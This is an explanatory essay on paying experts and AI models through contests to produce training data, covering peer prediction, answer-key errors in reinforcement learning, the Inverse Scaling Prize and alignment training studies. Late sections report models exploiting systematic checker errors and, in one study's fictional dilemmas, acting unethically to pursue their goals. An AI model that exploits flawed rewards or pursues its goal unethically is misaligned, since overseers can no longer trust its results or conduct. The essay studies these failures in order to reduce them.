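The simplest way to score judgments in a contest between reviewers is to include some items whose answers the buyer already knows. Centaur Labs, a data-labelling company, runs contests in which experts and AI models label the same cases, such as chest X-rays. It grades them on cases with known answers, then combines their labels, giving more weight to those who have been accurate. In one contest, 961 people estimated the calories in photographs of meals, producing 402,000 estimates for 3,490 records, or about 115 each.

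On the company's page, the combined estimates score 85.0, compared with 75.7 for the best person and 74.0 for the best AI model. However, the company labels a chart that includes the combined and AI scores "Illustrative data", so these figures are not evidence that the method works. The method is plausible because averaging many independent estimates usually cancels some of their errors.

Known answers make it pointless for reviewers to agree on a false answer, but reviewers can still share the correct ones. If everyone sees the same known items, two reviewers who compare notes may work out which items count towards their scores. The buyer also needs enough known items to distinguish better reviewers from worse ones. With 25 known items, a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time has only about a 79 per cent chance of outscoring one who is right 80 per cent of the time, and about a 10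 per cent chance of a tie. With 100 items, the better reviewer's chance of scoring higher rises to about 97 per cent.

### Paying reviewers to agree with each other

For many judgments, the buyer has too few known answers or none. Peer prediction methods pay each reviewer according to how her report relates to other people's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply these methods to AI models, to reward honest answers to questions too hard for the available supervisors. If everyone else is honest, a well-designed rule makes honesty the best response. But reviewers can also earn the reward by coordinating on reports that have nothing to do with what they saw.

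Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* with more than 3,000 people recruited online. Players in groups of three or four each received a sweet from one of two kinds of house, which gave out two types of sweet in different proportions. Each then told a clown which type she had, and could lie. Under one payment rule, a player whose claim matched another's earned $1.50 for one type of sweet or $1.20 for the other, while a mismatch earned 10 or 30 cents. Honest players could expect 91 cents. If everyone always named the same sweet, each would earn $1.50 or $1.20 and the clown would learn nothing.

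The players could not talk to each other, but they played 20 or 30 rounds and could see earlier claims. When coordination paid more than honesty, most players coordinated. Under other payment rules, players no longer profited from all naming the same sweet, and they stopped doing so, but they did not become honest. Most people told the truth consistently when their pay did not depend on others' claims. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) concludes that peer prediction made things worse in this experiment.

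*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that players in this game needed little effort to report honestly, and that nobody had told them honesty was an equilibrium. A chemist reviewing a question, by contrast, has to work to find out whether it is sound, so flat pay may not produce honest reviews as readily as it produced honest claims about sweets.

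Some newer rules subtract the amount of agreement that would occur by chance. This removes the reward for approving everything, because two people who always say yes would agree all the time by chance. In Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, the objection is that reviewers can still coordinate on something easy to see, such as a question's length. For example, suppose half of the questions are sound and half are long, and length has nothing to do with soundness. Honest reviewers agree 80 per cent of the time:

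| How both reviewers decide | Actual agreement | Agreement by chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Judge each question honestly | 80% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Approve only the long questions | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Reviewers can earn more by approving long questions than by judging honestly, with almost no work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no payment rule based only on reviewers' reports can always ensure that honesty pays best, because the buyer can't tell whether reviewers agree about quality or about something irrelevant, such as length.

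### Random checks by someone the buyer trusts

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose an alternative that drops peer comparisons. The buyer has a trusted expert assess a random share of the items, pays reviewers for agreeing with her on those, and pays a fixed sum for the rest. Reviewers gain nothing by coordinating, because their pay depends only on the trusted expert's judgment. The researchers show that this needs fewer trusted checks than a wide range of schemes that combine such checks with peer prediction. Two of them had earlier used a similar system for students grading each other's work, and report that it worked well over three years of a large class.

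These checks can cost the buyer nearly as much as the contest. Suppose the buyer checks one item in ten, and a careful reviewer agrees with the trusted expert 90 per cent of the time while a careless one agrees half the time. Care then raises the chance of a reward by 4 percentage points per item. If care costs the reviewer $20 per item, the reward must exceed $500 to make care worthwhile, and the buyer will pay a careful reviewer about $45 per item on average. In the contest, an $80 bonus comes to $40 for each of the two reviewers. Unlike KINA's audit, these checks also cover rejected items, so a reviewer can't avoid them by rejecting an item.

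### Comparing items instead of approving them

Agreement between reviewers is better evidence of honesty when they rank items than when they approve or reject each one. If reviewers are paid for agreeing, one who privately thinks a question is weak, but knows that most people approve nearly everything, will earn more by approving it too. She has less incentive to do this when she ranks several questions that nobody has prior reason to think better or worse than the others. If she finds the first better than the second, another competent reviewer probably will too.

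*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds a payment rule on this idea. The rule pays a reviewer according to how many pairs of items she and a randomly chosen peer put in the same order. If one ranks three replies A, B, C and the other ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two of the three pairs. When other reviewers are honest, no ranking gives her a better chance of reaching any given level of pay than her honest one. This is stochastic dominance again, applied to pay instead of quality, so reviewers who dislike risk also have a reason to be honest.

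The result assumes that there is a true order and that reviewers see it with independent errors. Reviewers could still coordinate by ranking items in the order they appear on the page, which the buyer can prevent by shuffling the items for each reviewer. Shuffling doesn't help if everyone ranks by length. The assumption of a true order fails when reviewers disagree about values, for example about how frankly a model should answer a question about a toxic compound. A reviewer who knows her view is unusual would then earn more by hiding it.

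### Why prizes for rank can reward misreporting

Giving a prize to whichever reviewer scores highest on one of these measures may encourage dishonest reports. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) notes that most peer-prediction methods guarantee honesty only if pay rises in proportion to the score. A reviewer who needs to come first may prefer a report that usually scores badly but occasionally scores very well. According to *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), adding random noise to the scores can restore honesty in a winner-take-all contest, but it may weaken the incentive to work. Chen and colleagues' rule avoids the problem of proportional pay, but it cannot choose a winner between two reviewers who are compared only with each other, because both get the same score.

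Forecasting contests show how strong the temptation can be. Suppose twenty experts all believe that an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening. The organiser scores each forecast by its squared error, so a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The lowest score wins, and a lottery breaks ties. One expert considers reporting certainty while the others stay honest:

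| Her forecast | Expected squared error | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 5% |
| 100% | 0.40 | 60% |

By distorting her forecast, the expert makes it less accurate on average but becomes twelve times as likely to win. The organiser learns less about the event and may reward her for the distortion. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with numerical estimates. If the other experts' estimates lie close together and the outcome is likely to be far from them, an expert can raise her chance of winning to nearly one half by placing her estimate just outside theirs. The paper also cites research showing that ordinary contests can still work well when only a few experts are skilled.

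The proposed solution, WOMAC, scores forecasts against a better estimate of the true probability than the outcome itself. For each question, it compares the expert's forecast with the average forecast of the peers who best predict actual events. Suppose an event with a 5 per cent chance happens. Scored against the outcome, an expert who said 6 per cent has a squared error of 0.88 and loses to one who said 30 per cent, whose error is 0.49. If the best peers' average was 4 per cent, WOMAC gives them errors of 0.0004 and 0.068, so the better forecaster wins.

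Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on two past forecasting competitions (1,683 forecasters on 50 questions, and 304 forecasters on 58 questions). WOMAC scores on some questions predicted people's accuracy on the rest better than ordinary scores did. This suggests the method is better at finding skilled forecasters, but it does not show that people would be more honest under it, because none of them were competing for a WOMAC score. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under certain conditions if the organiser scores forecasts against the true probabilities, but they have no such proof for WOMAC's estimates.

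A buyer of AI data could use the method where reference answers exist but are unreliable, such as diagnoses recorded by a single physician. It is harder to use for judgments of a model's conduct, because no later event reveals who was right. The buyer would have to identify the best judges another way, for instance by comparing a sample of their judgments with those of reviewers it already trusts.

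## What contests can and cannot buy for capability and alignment training

Honest reviewers can tell whether a question is sound, but not whether a model will learn anything from it. A buyer who trains on contest data also needs to know which qualities the contest rewarded, because entrants had no financial reason to provide others.

### Four properties of training data

Training data can be good in four separate ways. It is correct if the recorded answers and judgments are right. It is informative if the model can learn something new from it. It has good coverage if the whole collection represents the skills or situations the buyer cares about. It resembles real use if its items are like the requests people will make of the model. A question about the boiling point of water has a correct answer, but a current model would learn nothing from it. A puzzle about an obscure compound may be correct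 and informative, yet unlike anything users will ask.

In reinforcement learning, a buyer can estimate informativeness from the model's success rate. A common training method called GRPO rewards each attempt with 1 or 0 and favours those that beat the average for a group of attempts at the same question. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, note that the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward. If the model succeeds on a share p of its attempts, a group of 16 contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶:

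| Model's success rate | Chance that 16 attempts include both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 100% | 0% |

Contest scores usually measure only some of the four properties:

| What the contest scores | Correctness | Informativeness | Coverage | Resemblance to real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether current models fail | No, and wrong keys pass more easily | Only that the question is hard | No | No |
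| A panel's marks for each entry | As far as the panel can check | The panel's guess | Only if judges compare entries | The panel's opinion |
| The test score of a model trained on the entry | Indirectly | Yes, for that model | Only of what the test covers | Only if the test resembles real use |

Resemblance to real use gets the least attention, although a buyer with access to real requests could compare entries with a sample of them.

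### Why checkable answers suit contests

Contests work best for capability data whose answers a program can check. The program can mark thousands of entries by the same standard, so luck affects the ranking less than it would with human judges. Mistakes are also easier to fix. If a chemist shows that an answer key is wrong, the buyer can correct it and recalculate every score.

However, the program only checks whether an answer matches the key, and it can get even that wrong. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54 and 95 per cent of answers that were mathematically identical to the key but written differently. Tests of computer code more often make the opposite mistake and accept incorrect programs.

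In contests for task environments, the entrant supplies the checker as well as the task. An entrant may have an AI model write the checker, and in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 62 per cent of the tests that language models wrote for code repairs were defective. Before paying, a buyer can run each checker on several answers known to be right and several known to be wrong.

### What a wrong key does in training

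The chemist in the earlier example recorded 14 when the true answer was 12. Suppose a model attempts her question 16 times and answers 12 ten times, 14 twice and something else four times. GRPO weights each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

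| Model's answer | Attempts | Weight of each if the key is 12 | Weight of each if the key is 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | +0.77 | −0.38 |
| 14 | 2 | −1.29 | +2.65 |
| Other | 4 | −1.29 | −0.38 |

If the answer key is wrong, training pushes the model towards the chemist's mistake, but only if the model sometimes answers 14. If it never does, the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong key therefore does the most damage when the model is already inclined to make the same mistake.

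Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this damaging case in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier researchers had used a model's own wrong answers to mathematics problems as answer keys, and found that it learned almost as well from them as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these supposedly wrong keys and found that eight were right. They removed about 16 per cent of the whole set because those keys were correct, then retrained the model on the remaining 12,769 problems. They also tested random numbers as keys, and human errors in a collection of database queries.

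| Keys used in training | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% wrong (the model's own mistakes) | 1.5 points lower than with correct keys |
| 100% wrong (the model's own mistakes) | 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct keys |
| Random numbers | 7 to 28 points lower than before training |
| Database queries, 62% with human errors | 6 to 12 points lower than with corrected queries |

The model earned far more reward from its own mistakes than from correct keys because it already tended to make them, and training strengthened the habit. Five modified training methods, some designed for unreliable data, did not make up the loss when half the keys were wrong. The mathematics experiments used a fairly small model, but the database experiments included models with up to 685 billion parameters.

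The result for random keys is surprising because the model would rarely match them. One possible explanation is that GRPO gives a single success among 16 attempts a weight of 3.9, compared with 1.0 for each success when half the attempts succeed. Rare, accidental matches could therefore strongly influence training.

Other experiments found that models can tolerate many errors. *Rate or Fate?* divides reward errors into false positives, where a wrong answer earns a reward, and false negatives, where a right answer does not. According to Gupta and Joshi, if these errors occur at random, they weaken the average learning signal by a factor of

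J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

With rates of 10 and 20 per cent, for example, J is 0.7, so the model should learn more slowly but in the right direction. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information, and if it is negative, the model learns the wrong thing. In one study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, which makes J 0.2. The model still reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent, so a positive J does not guarantee that training will work.

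Zhu and Kang object that random reversals differ from the errors of a fixed answer key and checker. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that the kind of error matters more than the rate. In one controlled experiment they describe, accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent when the checker made a systematic error that the model could learn to exploit.

Contest data probably falls between these cases. A model filter rejects a wrong key if the models make the same mistake, so the wrong keys that pass should be less harmful to those models than the ones Zhu and Kang used. This is an inference from how the filter works, and it may not hold for a later model, which could share an expert's mistake even if the earlier ones did not. At the 15 to 29 per cent error rates that auditors found in Humanity's Last Exam, a buyer should expect wrong keys to make training less effective, even if it still improves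 the model overall.

### When a higher score says little about the data

Training a model on each entry and measuring its improvement would not let a buyer avoid these questions, because a model can improve for reasons unrelated to the quality of the data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a model on strings of random text, accompanied by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and assigned rewards by tossing a coin. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. Neither the random text nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had.

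Researchers disagree about why such gains occur. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links them to one model family's memorisation of test material. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are, and concludes that they cannot replace real rewards.

A contest that ranks entries by the results of reinforcement learning needs a control. The buyer can train the same model on the same questions with random rewards and credit the entry only with the improvement beyond what that run achieves. Otherwise, the buyer may pay $10,000 for an improvement that random rewards would have produced.

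### Paying people to fool a model

Rewarding questions that a model gets wrong can also narrow the data's coverage and make it less like real use. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 online workers either to try to fool one of two language models or to write questions with no model involved. The workers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each.

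Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions. Those trying to fool a model also earned a $0.15 bounty for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. A separate group checked about a fifth of the questions.

The researchers then trained several models on equal numbers of questions of each type. These are the shares of test questions that a model called RoBERTa answered exactly right:

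| Test | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on all kinds of attempts to fool BERT | Trained only on successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| DROP (also written to fool models) | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 41.3% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 66.4% | 65.4% | 60.0% |

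Training RoBERTa on questions written to fool BERT helped it on tests that people had written for the same purpose, but hurt it on most others. Training BERT itself on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside datasets than training it on the questions written to fool it.

The same workers wrote the questions for the last two columns, but keeping only the successful attempts lowered accuracy on four of the five tests. This is especially relevant to contests because a model filter makes the same selection.

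Workers offered the bonus also asked about different things. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suspect that BERT was good at questions about dates, so workers learned to avoid them. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of seeing the model's answers, and it used models far weaker than today's. Adding the questions that fooled the model to an existing dataset did less harm than training on them alone, which suggests that they are more useful as a supplement.

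Later work has used a model's failures to decide which existing data to label. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built reward models, which score replies by how well they match people's preferences. They found comparisons that their model misjudged, searched a large pool for similar ones and had language models label those, guided by examples that people had checked. This targets a model's weaknesses without paying anyone to invent questions that fool it. Their best model outperformed earlier open models on all seven benchmarks they used, although the method included many other changes.

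### When there is no answer key

Alignment data often has no answer key. Nobody can calculate the best reply to a user who asks about a toxic compound, so a contest has to score entries by a panel's opinion, agreement among peers or observed misbehaviour.

When a panel judges the entries, entrants have a reason to write what the judges like. An entrant who disagrees with the panel's view of a reply can offer only another opinion, whereas a chemist can show her calculations to dispute an answer key. Scoring people by their agreement with peers is cheaper, but it can reward them for hiding unusual views.

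Buyers have to use judgement even when they pay for observed misbehaviour, which seems more objective because anyone can see what the model did. They must decide whether the behaviour was wrong, how serious it was and how often it must recur to count. They must also define what counts as a separate finding in the payment rule. Suppose a buyer divides $10,000 among examples of unsafe behaviour, and receives 40 variations on one problem and one example of each of three others. Equal payment per example would spend 93 per cent of the money on the first problem. Equal payment per problem would allot $2,500 to each, but somebody would have to judge which examples described the same problem.

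Even a correct and serious finding only describes a situation in which the model behaves badly. To turn it into a training example, the buyer also needs someone to write or approve a better response.

#### Paid and unpaid judges

The simplest alignment data is a record of which of two replies a person prefers. Developers often pay annotators for this and can monitor their work. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) considers the unpaid alternative, in which a chatbot occasionally asks its users to choose between two replies. These comparisons closely resemble real use, and users know best what they wanted. But users have no financial reason to choose carefully, and the developer cannot easily check a judgment about a question that only one person asked.

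Cai and Li propose taking one reply from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. They assume that a user prefers the stronger model's reply with probability

½ + η(μ − ½)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model in about 70 of 100 comparisons, while a user who clicks at random chooses it in about 50. The developer can estimate each user's attentiveness from these choices and discard careless users' data.

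The simplest form of the method assumes that all attentive users prefer the stronger model equally often. A careful user who dislikes that model's style would look careless, and the developer would discard her judgments. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their questions into account, which should help when preferences differ because people ask different things, but less when people ask the same question and hold different values. A contest that rewarded paid judges for matching the majority would have the same weakness.

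Paid annotators need rules as well as supervision. In the Skywork project, annotators followed written guidelines for each kind of task and had to use a search engine when checking facts. They could consult AI models but not rely on them entirely, and they remained responsible for the final judgment. The researchers selected 26 million comparisons from 40 million, mostly automatically.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

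A 2022 contest shows that important examples of misbehaviour are hard to buy, even with large prizes. Larger language models usually perform better, but on some tasks they perform worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize* offered $250,000 for such tasks because the organisers thought the pattern often indicated an alignment failure. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, recommended a $49,500 grant to the research nonprofit FAR AI to support the contest.

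Entrants submitted a dataset of at least 300 examples, an argument for why the task mattered, and graphs of how models of different sizes performed. The contest ran in two rounds from June to October 2022. People who entered the first round received reviews and could submit an improved version in the second. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rounds attracted 50 and 49 submissions.

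| Prize | Number offered | Value of each | Number awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand | 1 | $100,000 | 0 |
| Second | 5 | $20,000 | 0 |
| Third | Up to 10 | $5,000 | 11 |

The 11 awards were worth at most $55,000, or 22 per cent of the advertised total. That is about $560 per submission, instead of the $2,500 entrants might have expected from the advertised budget. The scheme resembled a bounty as well as a contest, because the organisers required winners to meet a standard and could leave prizes unawarded.

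#### How the organisers judged entries

Reviewers marked each entry from 1 to 5 on six criteria:

- how clearly performance fell as models grew
- how harmful failure on the task could be
- how much the task revealed about why models fail
- how new the idea was
- how surprising the result was
- how well the examples represented the task

Several safeguards made the first criterion hard to game. Entrants could test their tasks on public models, but the organisers also ran them on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so an entrant could not succeed just by exploiting the quirks of one model family. The rubric also covered whether the result would recur if someone rebuilt the dataset from its description, which guarded against hand-picked examples.

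The organisers also checked the answer keys, because an entrant could create apparent inverse scaling by swapping the labels "true" and "false", so that better models disagreed with the key more often. Workers from Surge AI answered at least 50 random examples from each winning task and agreed with the keys 98 to 100 per cent of the time. These checks were more practical than they would have been for Humanity's Last Exam, because people without specialist training could easily do most of the tasks.

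One winning task asked models to round numbers to a given number of significant figures, and some larger models consistently counted decimal places instead. Another asked models to copy a sentence containing a deliberate mistake, and larger models were more likely to correct it. Both are failures to follow instructions, but neither is obviously dangerous.

The organisers withheld the top prizes mainly because entries did not demonstrate serious real-world consequences. Their post *Inverse Scaling Prize* adds that robust inverse scaling was rare, that many tasks felt niche, and that many datasets explored only small variations, sometimes from a single template. Larger prizes might have attracted more attempts, but they could not have created important examples if few existed. The organisers had asked for coverage, but because they paid each entrant for a single task, the rule encouraged coverage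 within an entry more than across the collection.

#### What happened as models improved

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 winning tasks on a model trained with about five times as much computing power as any in the contest. Performance still fell as models got larger on only four tasks, while it fell and then recovered on six and improved steadily on one. With one worked example in the prompt, the largest model also did better on those four tasks, and none of them still showed inverse scaling.

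Some of the tasks remained unsolved, since the largest model often did no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues later reported that GPT-4 did well on several tasks but still did poorly on one that required it to change the ending of a famous quotation.

The idea of inverse scaling outlasted most of the contest's individual results. Research on inverse scaling, including the contest, prompted *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which created new tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found inverse scaling on 115 of 1,485 questions from five standard tests. Selecting questions because larger models did worse on them probably exaggerates the effect, but the pattern had not disappeared. The contest produced useful research material, but anyone paying for a lasting measure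 of alignment would have had to keep replacing the tasks.

### Training on cases close to the test

The contest collected data for testing models. If a buyer trains a model on examples of misbehaviour, the model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble those examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using a test of fictional dilemmas in which an AI model can pursue its goal by acting unethically. Without further training, the model acted unethically in 22 per cent of cases. They then trained it on different sets of AI-written conversations, measuring the size of each set in tokens (words or parts of words).

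| Additional training data | Size | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, with good behaviour and better reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice was much less like the test, because the user rather than the model faced the dilemma and the model only had to give thoughtful advice. It still worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. Training on the advice also did better in a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour, whereas training on situations like the test had not reduced misbehaviour in such audits.

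The quality of the responses mattered too. When preparing the advice, the researchers had a model rewrite each response to follow Anthropic's published principles more closely. Misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when they left out this step. A contest that paid only for finding difficult situations would not reward good responses.

In another experiment, the researchers made their training situations more varied by adding tool descriptions and more complex instructions. The model's behaviour on the dilemmas improved faster, even though it did not need the tools. All these results come from one company's models and training methods, and the tests covered a limited range of misbehaviour.

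Entrants have a reason to submit whatever resembles past winners, so contest entries might cluster around one score and generalise just as narrowly. This is an inference, because Kutasov and colleagues did not study contests or data from competing experts. There are signs of such clustering even without cash prizes. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on a popular benchmark used the same base model or very similar training data. Scores on that benchmark were also an unreliable guide to wider performance. One model scored 95.0 on it but averaged 71.0 across seven benchmarks, while one of the researchers' own models scored 90.3 and averaged 75.2.

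The comparison is also open to doubt. Hundreds of experts may write more varied situations than one company's AI-written dataset contains, even if they all pursue the same score. The near copies of the test worked much better once the responses included good reasoning, so similarity to the test was not the only problem.

A buyer could test the inference by randomly dividing entrants into two groups with the same prizes. It would tell one group exactly which test determines the score, and the other only what kinds of behaviour it cares about. It would then train two copies of the same model, one on each group's data, using equal amounts. If the first group's model did better on the announced test but worse in unfamiliar situations, the contest's score would have made the data narrower.
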